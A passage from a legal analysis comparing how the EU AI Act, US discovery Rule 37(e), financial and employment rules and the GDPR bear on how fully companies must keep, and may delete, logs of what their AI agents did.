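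Rule 37(e) does not change the figures for case 2, because it does not penalize a company for never having had a log. It mainly affects when a company that has a log can safely delete it.

Rules differ in how much they let a company leave out of its logs. A log might contain only the time and type of each action, such as "email sent, 02:14".

| Rule | Would this log be enough? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Possibly, except for biometric identification, because the Act leaves most contents open |
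| California's four-year rule | Probably, if the employer has no other data to keep |
| Financial rules on communications | No, if the agent wrote to customers, because the firm has to keep the messages |
| The 2019 proposal | No, because a court would presume the missing facts |
| Product Liability Directive | Often, because the developer can disclose only what it has, though a court may presume a defect for other reasons |
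| Rule 37(e) | Yes, because nobody lost the missing details |
| Justice Department memorandum | Probably not, because nobody could reconstruct what the agent did |

Of the rules in force, the two that a company can most easily satisfy with a poor log also apply most mechanically. Prosecutors can recognize that a log containing only times is inadequate, but they will rarely look at one.

### Does privacy law require deletion?

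A company may object that it cannot keep full logs because privacy law requires it to delete them. This objection has a real basis in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires and often gives people a right to have their data erased. The AI Act does not override this, because its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only where data protection law does not provide otherwise. The 2026 amendments also leave the GDPR unaffected.

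But the GDPR also lets a company process data it needs to meet a legal duty, and the right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and for bringing or defending legal claims. Once Article 26 applies, an employer could cite it to refuse a job applicant who wanted the hiring agent's log erased after a month. Until then, the employer will usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in keeping the log and weigh that against the applicant's interests. The postponement has therefore made full logs optional and somewhat harder to justify under privacy law.

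Even so, privacy law gives a company no reason to leave non-personal facts out of the log. The bracket price, the quantity, the contract clause and the model's version are business data. The manager's name is personal data, but the company could delete it on a fixed date unless somebody had complained. German law similarly sets a later deletion date for an automated car's data after an accident.

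Sometimes the two kinds of law conflict, as they did in Judge Wang's order to OpenAI. Robinson's list of things to watch includes how prosecutors treat retention choices made for privacy reasons. A company that chose zero data retention to protect its customers can explain why its provider has no copy of the log, but it may still have to explain why it didn't keep a copy itself.
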